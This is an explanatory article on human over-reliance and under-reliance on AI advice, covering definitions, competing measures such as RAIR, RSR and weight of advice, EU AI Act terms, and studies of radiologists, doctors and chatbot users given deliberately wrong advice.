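# Over-reliance on AI advice and how the EU AI Act treats it

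## What are over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice?

AI systems advise people on decisions that people still formally make, such as whom to interview, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Over-reliance means following such advice when it is wrong, or following it more than its quality warrants. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting or discounting advice that is right. Psychologists and engineers studied both errors in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots became common. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses over-reliance under the name "automation bias".

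A hospital recruiter filling a nursing post might use software that ranks the applicants and suggests whom to invite and whom to turn down. Each suggestion is right or wrong, depending on whether the applicant would do the job well, and the recruiter either follows it or goes against it, which makes four possible outcomes. The table's labels for them come from Schoeffer and colleagues. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, uses the same labels to sort its participants' decisions.

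| | The recruiter follows the software | The recruiter goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| **The software is right** | She invites a good nurse whom it ranked high (correct adherence) | She turns down a good nurse whom it ranked high (detrimental override: under-reliance) |
| **The software is wrong** | She turns down a good nurse whom it ranked too low (detrimental adherence: over-reliance) | She notices the mistake and invites the nurse (corrective override) |

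Appropriate reliance means distinguishing right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. A recruiter can avoid under-reliance by following every suggestion the software makes, or avoid over-reliance by ignoring them all, but neither approach involves judging whether a suggestion is right.

The table leaves out what the recruiter thought before she saw the ranking. Suppose she had read the nurse's application and wrongly decided to reject it, then found that the software's advice was the same. On the broad definition this is over-reliance, since she accepted wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, on which over-reliance occurs only when a person starts with the right answer and gives it up for the machine's wrong one. If the person's initial answer matches the machine's, nobody can infer reliance. Researchers have not settled on either definition. *From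 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broad definition, ten used a version of the narrow one, and two assessed whether the machine's influence had done good or harm.

The narrow definition is appealing because it counts only mistakes that the advice visibly caused, but it can miss other influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from more than one AI system. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to adopt correct advice rose to 64.5%. Under the narrow definition, those cases count as under-reliance because the teams passed over a right answer, even though they were also relying on a system that was wrong.

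Both definitions assume that advice is either right or wrong, which fits quiz questions better than much of what people now ask language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's answer can be partly correct, or can concern a life choice with no agreed standard of correctness. They therefore define over-reliance more loosely, as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and they include delegating decisions that one should not delegate.

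### From autopilots to attitudes

The vocabulary comes from research on automation, much of it in aviation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms. If a fault is rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good, and designers who forget this when they set its sensitivity teach operators to ignore it. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how the remaining human operators will perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may result from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

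Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* explained both errors in terms of trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too much on a faulty navigation system, which took them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argued that trust should match what the machine can do, and called trust that exceeds its capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust.

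Trust should match a system's capability on average, but it should also rise and fall with that capability and be specific to particular functions. For example, the recruiter might reasonably trust her software to find a language certificate in a file but distrust its interpretation of a three-year career gap.

Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may think poorly of the AI's ranking and follow it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that lead people to rely on AI. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether people follow a system when they should, and Raees and Papangelis criticise earlier research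 for treating trust as a stand-in for reliance.

### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers commonly divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The recruiter commits an error of commission if she rejects a nurse's application because the software marks the nurse as unlicensed, although a valid licence is in the file. She commits an error of omission if the software fails to flag an expired licence and she does not check because she received no warning.

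Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is a slackening of attention to a machine that has worked well so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and tries to explain both through attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by how the machine fails. They studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, and associated wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. By that distinction, the recruiter's failure to notice the expired licence is complacency, though writers who count omissions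 as automation bias would classify it as that. Because the labels overlap, it is safer to ask what the machine did and what the person failed to check.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues, who credit the name to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, suggest that people under-rely because they overrate their own ability, remember a machine's past errors, or cannot see how it reached its answer. Under-reliance also has causes other than aversion. For example, a recruiter with no prejudice against software can misread a good application and override a correct suggestion.

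*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study involving community health workers in India, argues that over-reliance is more serious than under-reliance. A health worker who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. One who accepts a wrong answer may do harm she would not otherwise have done. This argument is persuasive where the fallback is sound, but much weaker where the person does badly alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a participant who overrode the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

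### Judging by the outcome or by what the person could know

The main dispute over the definition is whether it is appropriate to follow a generally reliable adviser when its advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) named the two positions in *In Search of Verifiability*. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out right and rejects advice that turns out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever party, human or machine, is expected to do better.

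An invented example shows how far apart the positions can be. Suppose the software judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly, the recruiter alone would judge 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The 100 applicants then divide as follows.

| | Recruiter alone would be right | Recruiter alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Software wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The recruiter and the software disagree about 34 applicants, and the software is right about 27 of them. If she knows only the track records, her best policy is to follow the software every time, which gives 90 correct decisions. If reliance is judged by outcome, she over-relies ten times under this policy. If she instead keeps her own opinion whenever they disagree, she over-relies only three times but makes 70 correct decisions.

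Fok and Weld think that results like this count against grading by outcome, and they give a more extreme example. A person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure, follows the system's advice, and gets one of its rare errors. To Fok and Weld, it seems perverse to call that reliance inappropriate, much like blaming a patient for going to the best doctor in the world when the treatment fails. They also describe two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail and receive the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though no one could have told the two apart.

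One argument for grading reliance by outcome is that researchers can observe whether the advice was wrong and whether the person took it, without having to reconstruct the person's reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* grades this way and sets the ideal rate of both over-reliance and under-reliance at 0%, though it grants that this would take well-calibrated systems and discerning users. A better argument is that if a good track record is enough to justify following the machine, it justifies always following it, and the human check adds nothing. Raees and Papangelis say that users who accept everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying with it, whatever their score. Fok and Weld concede much of this, writing that a policy based only on past performance can never make person and machine together outperform the better of the two.

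The dispute is therefore about which information should count in judging what the person could expect. At a minimum, track records count. Fok and Weld also include the features of the case at hand. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which works well in general but badly in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, suppose that in five of the seven cases where the recruiter alone would have been right, the software had missed a valid licence that was plainly in the application. Under either view, following the software in those five cases was over-reliance. In the other two, nothing in the file revealed the mistake, so following the software was over-reliance only under the outcome view.

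Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the strategy view into a formal definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare this share with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever recommendation has the better expected result. A person over-relies if their share is higher than this benchmark and under-relies if it is lower. They treat choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the AI as a separate kind of loss, whatever the person's overall share.

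They want a new definition because the usual one leads to contradictions, and the invented recruiter can illustrate the one they describe. Suppose she follows the software in 30 of the 34 disagreements, chosen more or less at random, and it is right in 24 of them and wrong in 6. She ends with 88 correct decisions, better than her own 70 but short of the software's 90. With only the track records to go on, she should have followed it more. But a count of her mistakes suggests she followed it too much, because she accepted wrong advice nine times (the six, and the three where both were wrong) and rejected right advice only three times. A manager who relied on that count would tell her to be more sceptical, which would make her results worse.

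Grading by outcome can also raise people's scores when they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. Participants followed the advice more often but did not get better at judging it. Because the advice was right in 75% of the trials, following it more often raised their scores, and someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have scored 75%.

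The strategy view better explains when a person has made a mistake in relying on advice. However, Guo and colleagues' definition describes a pattern across many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine whether the recruiter over-relied on the ranking of one particular nurse, which is what the nurse would want to know. For that, someone has to establish what was in the file and whether the recruiter had the time and knowledge to see it. Most experiments count outcomes instead, and their figures are best read as counts of wrong advice accepted, which do not establish whether anyone was at fault.

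### Four terms from the AI Act

The Act places duties on providers and deployers rather than on "the user" in general. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is the company selling the ranking software. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system in the course of its work. Here that is the hospital, and the recruiter works under its authority.

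High-risk AI systems are those that fall under the Act's listed uses, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates, or under its regulated products. They face the strictest requirements short of a ban. One requirement is human oversight, which means people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

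## How is reliance on AI advice measured?

Researchers measure reliance by recording what people do with AI advice, because self-reports are only a rough guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

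### The advice-taking experiment

Researchers usually measure reliance on AI advice with an advice-taking experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the AI is the advisor. Suppose researchers want to know how loan officers use software that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They collect files on past loans whose outcomes they know. For each loan, an officer reads the file and predicts whether the borrower will repay. The officer then sees the software's prediction and either keeps or changes the answer. The researchers compare the officer's first answer, the software's prediction and the officer's final answer with what the borrower actually did.

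Experiments differ in whether people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues describe a model experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 criminal defendants without help, then judge the same 20 again with an AI's advice, earning 50 cents for each correct answer in the second round. Other experiments skip the first answer and show the advice together with the case. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before giving advice and four showed the advice at once, so at least two used both methods.

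If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An officer who thinks a borrower can afford €200 a month, sees the software suggest €300 and settles on €250 has a weight of advice of 50/100, or 0.5. Zero means that he ignored the advice and 1 that he adopted it completely. The formula does not work if the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, so anyone taking the formula from there should invert it.)

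Weight of advice measures only how much the advice influenced an estimate, not whether it made the estimate more accurate. If the borrower can really afford €210, the officer's first estimate was off by €10 and his revised one by €40, but the weight of advice would be 0.5 whatever the borrower could afford.

### One officer and 100 loans

There are more measures for yes/no questions, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. The software judges 80 of 100 loans correctly, and the officer's first answer is correct for 60. The table shows how their correct answers overlap and what the officer does after seeing the advice.

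| | AI right (80 loans) | AI wrong (20 loans) |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right (60)** | 46 loans: he keeps the right answer in all of them | 14 loans: he keeps the right answer in 8 and switches to the wrong one in 6 |
| **First answer wrong (40)** | 34 loans: he switches to the right answer in 24 and keeps the wrong one in 10 | 6 loans: he keeps the wrong answer in all of them |

He ends with 46 + 24 + 8 = 78 right answers. If he had followed the AI every time, he would have had 80. If he had known exactly when to follow it and when to keep his own answer, he would have had 94, since at least one of them was right about all but six loans.

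| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice / all cases | 82/100 = 82% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer / cases of initial disagreement | 30/48 = 62.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected / all right advice | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first | 24/34 = 0.71 |
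| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Final accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 78/100 = 78% |

The agreement fraction is the easiest of these to calculate and the least informative. In 52 of the 82 matches, the officer had already reached the AI's answer on his own, so he would have agreed with it even if he had never looked at the advice. The switch fraction leaves out those 52 matches, but it counts his 24 improvements and six new mistakes alike. Its definition also varies. Raees and Papangelis divide switches by initial disagreements in their appendix, as the table does, but describe a share of all decisions in their main text, which would make the fraction 30%.

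Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates do, but comparing them can mislead. The officer accepted wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times, but his over-reliance rate is 60% and his under-reliance rate is 12.5% because the AI gave four times as much right advice as wrong. The gap between the rates can therefore make trusting the AI too much look like his main fault. The over-reliance rate also includes six cases in which he had the wrong answer before the AI confirmed it.

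RAIR and RSR address that last difficulty. Raees and Papangelis credit them to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, who objected that the older rates could not distinguish a person who judged the advice well from one who happened to agree with it. Both measures therefore use only the 48 loans on which the officer and the AI first disagreed. The officer switched to the AI's answer in 71% of the cases where he was wrong and the AI was right (RAIR), and kept his own answer in 57% of the cases where he was right and the AI was wrong (RSR).

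RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because an officer who accepted all the AI's advice would have a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and one who never changed his mind would have a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Even together, they don't show how many cases each figure is based on. Here RSR is based on 14 loans, so a single loan moves it by seven percentage points. If the officer had judged only 20 loans in the same proportions, it would be based on about three. The two measures also affect the number of right answers unequally. Raising his RAIR by 0.1 would give him 3.4 more right answers per 100 loans, while the same rise in RSR would give him 1.4 more.

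Final accuracy is presumably what the bank cares about most. The advice helped the officer improve from 60% to 78%, though the bank would have made slightly fewer mistakes by using the software without him. But final accuracy doesn't show what he should do differently. A second officer could reach 78% by switching to right advice 32 times out of 34 and giving up all 14 of his own right answers when the advice was wrong. A third could also reach 78% by keeping all 14 and switching to right advice only 18 times. The second needs to question the software more, while the third needs to accept its advice more often.

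An "over-reliance rate" can also be calculated in several ways. The table divides by all the wrong advice. The narrow definition leaves out cases where the officer was already wrong, which gives 6/14, or 43%. Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same six mistakes by all 48 disagreements, which gives 12.5%. Their under-reliance rate is 10/48, or 21%, so by their formulas this officer under-relies more than he over-relies, the opposite of what the table suggests. Comparing such rates across papers therefore requires checking the denominators.

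In real data too, a combined score can hide a lack of improvement in one of its components. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but they did not help participants override more of the wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Three views of the same answers

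Raees and Papangelis trace the competing measures to three views of what reliance is. The traditional view uses the broad definition of over-reliance, and the appropriateness view, which produced RAIR and RSR, uses the narrow one. The dominance view is based on whether the machine's influence improved or damaged the decision. Their review classifies the eight possible sequences of answers under each view, and the table adds the number of loans from the example.

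| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Loans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 10 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
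| wrong | right | right | 24 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 46 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

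The dominance labels are easy to misread. In the fourth row, the officer was wrong, the AI was right and he rightly took its advice, but in the dominance view this is "beneficial over-reliance". "Over" means that the person gave way to the AI, whether or not he should have. As *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, the dominance view also expresses the AI's good and bad influence as odds ratios, while RAIR and RSR are proportions.

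The same paper points out how strict the appropriateness view is. It counts a person's reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The loan officer corrected 24 of his own mistakes but still fails this condition, because he ended with 78 right answers and the AI alone had 80. If he had switched to right advice three more times, he would have reached 81 and passed. The condition makes sense for a bank deciding whether to keep a human in the process, but it is an odd measure of how well the officer uses advice, because it depends so heavily on how good the AI is. An officer who used advice less skilfully could pass with a weaker AI.

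The traditional rates are suited to measuring how much bad advice gets through, because a customer wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether the software misled the officer or confirmed his mistake. Measuring how the software affected the officer's judgment also requires his first answers. Researchers could avoid choosing between the two approaches by publishing the eight counts in the table, from which readers can calculate all the yes/no measures above.

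Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported an over-reliance rate and only eight reported an under-reliance rate. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably provides even less evidence about whether people's reliance was appropriate.

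### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

The loan officer's results could mean that he follows the AI too rarely or that he misjudges when to follow it. Guo and colleagues' framework separates these two faults by comparing four scores.

The baseline is the score a rational person would get by always following whichever is better overall, the officer or the AI, which here is 80. The benchmark is the best score possible when choosing between their two answers case by case, which is 94 if the files contain enough information to reveal every mistake. The third score is that of an imaginary officer who follows the AI exactly as often as the real one but chooses perfectly when to do so. The fourth is the real officer's score, 78.

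The real officer followed the AI in 30 of the 48 disagreements. His imaginary counterpart would also follow it 30 times, always when it was right. He would keep his own answer in the other 18 cases and be right in 14 of them. With the 46 loans on which everyone was right from the start, he would score 46 + 30 + 14 = 90. The two losses are then:

reliance loss = (94 − 90) / (94 − 80) = 0.29

discrimination loss = (90 − 78) / (94 − 80) = 0.86

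The denominator is the most that the officer and the AI together could gain over the better of the two alone. The losses add up to more than 1 because the officer finished below the baseline. He lost four loans by following the AI at the wrong rate and 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

The manager should therefore work on choosing when to follow the AI. He already chooses better than chance, since picking his 30 switches at random would have given him an average of 72.5 right answers. But if his judgment can't be improved further, he would still get two more loans right by always following the AI.

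Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. A designer trying to correct over-reliance might make people more sceptical of the AI in general, which would not address this larger problem.

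In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by considering their answers alongside the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Without the baseline and the benchmark, a reader might have blamed the participants for failing to improve on the AI's answers.

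The framework's main weakness is the benchmark, because researchers cannot easily establish what a perfectly rational person could have learned from a file. No two files are quite alike, so researchers cannot directly observe how often borrowers with exactly the same details repay. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treat each recorded outcome as if the file had revealed it, and they acknowledge that this gives an upper limit for the benchmark. It can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad than they are, because it counts mistakes that nobody could have caught. As a check, Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases and worked out the best choice for each group, and they report that their conclusions held.

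The framework can also weight mistakes by their cost, which RAIR and RSR cannot do. If a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as a missed good one, the scores can reflect that. However, the framework only covers choices between two answers, so it does not apply when the officer sets a monthly payment between their own figure and the software's. Guo and colleagues expect that in practice any attempt to reduce one loss will affect the other.

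### How far the experiments resemble real decisions

Most of these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they treat it. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the defendant's profile, and others had to make their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

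Both readings come from one dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction still matters, because designers also propose asking people for a first answer as one remedy for over-reliance. An experiment that requires a first answer therefore already applies part of that remedy. Over-reliance could well be more common in an office where the software shows its ranking before anyone opens a file than in such an experiment.

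A control group partly solves the problem. Suppose one group of officers judges the loans without advice and another sees the advice from the start. On the 20 loans where the AI is wrong, the unaided group makes six mistakes and the advised group makes 12. The advice therefore accounts for six extra mistakes, and nobody had to give an answer before seeing it. But this is a net figure for the group. It does not show which officers gave up a right answer, so it cannot be used to calculate an RSR for any of them.

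The people and AI systems in these experiments also differ from those in a bank or a hospital. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, mostly recruited online, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Participants identified leaves, solved mazes and sorted hotel reviews. In seven studies, researchers simulated the AI by making up its advice. This let them control exactly when the AI was wrong, which is useful for measurement, but participants may not behave as they would with a system they have used for months. Most of the studies measured isolated decisions, not how reliance changes as people get to know a system.

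Outside the laboratory, the right answer is often unavailable. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and a hospital never sees how the nurses it rejected would have worked. An employer can plant known errors, but its ordinary records usually contain only the advice and the final decision. From those it can calculate an agreement fraction, which for the loan officer was 82% and showed almost nothing about his judgment. Automation bias is also harder to prove in court without a record of the person's first answer, before they saw the advice.

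When a personal or moral question has no right answer, researchers can measure how often advice changes people's minds, but they can't calculate an over-reliance rate, because that requires knowing which advice was wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent. The paper itself takes another approach and looks at reasons, studying how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations match their own views but whose reasoning may rest on different values. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that uncritical agreement is harder to detect on such questions and could matter more, since it can affect a person's well-being and independence.

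Another approach is to count publicly reported failures. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI, for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. Three language models labelled the reports, and a case counted only if all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. This is evidence that over-reliance causes harm outside laboratories, but the counts can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many decisions people made with AI or how many mistakes went unreported.

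### Signs of over-reliance in chat

Conversations with chatbots are harder still to measure, because the advice is spread across many replies. Someone planning a holiday often starts without an answer in mind and may ask a dozen questions, using each reply to frame the next question. A mistake in the third reply might end up in the final plan or drop out along the way. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether over-reliance shows in how people scroll, type and paste during the conversation.

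They recruited 77 participants from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chatbot built on GPT-4 that they had instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them. There were three tasks, each with a limit of 15 minutes:

- Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
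- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false claims to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of the planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking task, it depended on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to sort similar stretches into 154 groups. They kept the 54 groups in which over-reliance scores were consistent between two portions of the data. In 18 of those, the scores were unusually high or low.

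In the trip task, people with high over-reliance scores copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the summary task, high scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and moved large blocks of text, while low scorers went to particular words and changed them. In both tasks, low scorers tended to read the instructions and the material before turning to the chatbot, a pattern that never appeared in a high-scoring group.

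The other two patterns come from the ranking task. Some high scorers switched between the chatbot and their answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds to check its reply for each item, whereas low scorers read the reply and then completed the ranking by themselves. Nine participants, all in a high-scoring group, paused for a long time and then typed and deleted questions to the chatbot. They stopped to think, but they took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the mistake. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported explaining to the chatbot why they disagreed, and wrote that "it convinced me".

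This last pattern is a reason not to treat a pause as evidence of independent checking. The others are less certain. Each appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour in someone who does not particularly trust the chatbot. They also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Because they used both portions of their data to decide which groups to keep, the patterns still need testing on new users.

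The scores count only errors that people kept, so a participant who ignored the chatbot entirely would get a perfect score on the summary and the trip, no matter how much correct information they discarded. The study therefore doesn't measure under-reliance. Its chatbot was also deliberately set up to make far more mistakes than a good one would, which made pasting whole paragraphs a bad idea. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same habit would often lead to a correct result, and an employer who monitored copying and pasting couldn't tell the two situations apart without checking the text.

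## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and what makes it more likely?

Rates of over-reliance vary widely between tasks. In a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one in 12 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), people who consulted a chatbot about reasoning puzzles accepted about 80% of its wrong answers. The figures differ partly because the first excludes pathologists who were already wrong, while the second includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The rest of the gap depends on who was using the AI, how easily they could check its answers and how it failed.

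### Doctors given wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

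| Radiologists | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic. The radiologists always had advice, so the table does not show how many of the 12 scans they would have graded correctly alone. If those scans were harder than the rest, that would explain some of the fall in accuracy. Sánchez (2026) adds, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

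A smaller study in Sánchez's review did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. These are errors of omission, since the readers saw no prompt, and studies of wrong suggestions don't cover them. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to routine screening.

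Language models can mislead doctors too, including doctors who have learned about the models' faults. In a randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

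*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it is averaged over all six patients. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, they lowered scores by about 28 points for each patient affected. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

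However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference between the groups combines two effects. The doctors who received planted errors got bad advice on three patients, and they also missed the good advice that the other group got on those patients.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure, an automation bias rate of about 7%. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. The 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments, which include every case in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. It is therefore not the rate at which experts followed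 wrong advice. A more informative figure is the 57% of switches that made the answer worse.

### Chatbots and reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether people think for themselves when a chatbot is available. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, they used puzzles that tend to lead people to a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

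In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants with access to the chat opened it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

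The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because the planted errors were the mistakes that people tend to make unaided. Participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. But participants opened the chat for only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If having access made no difference when they left the chat closed, using it lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

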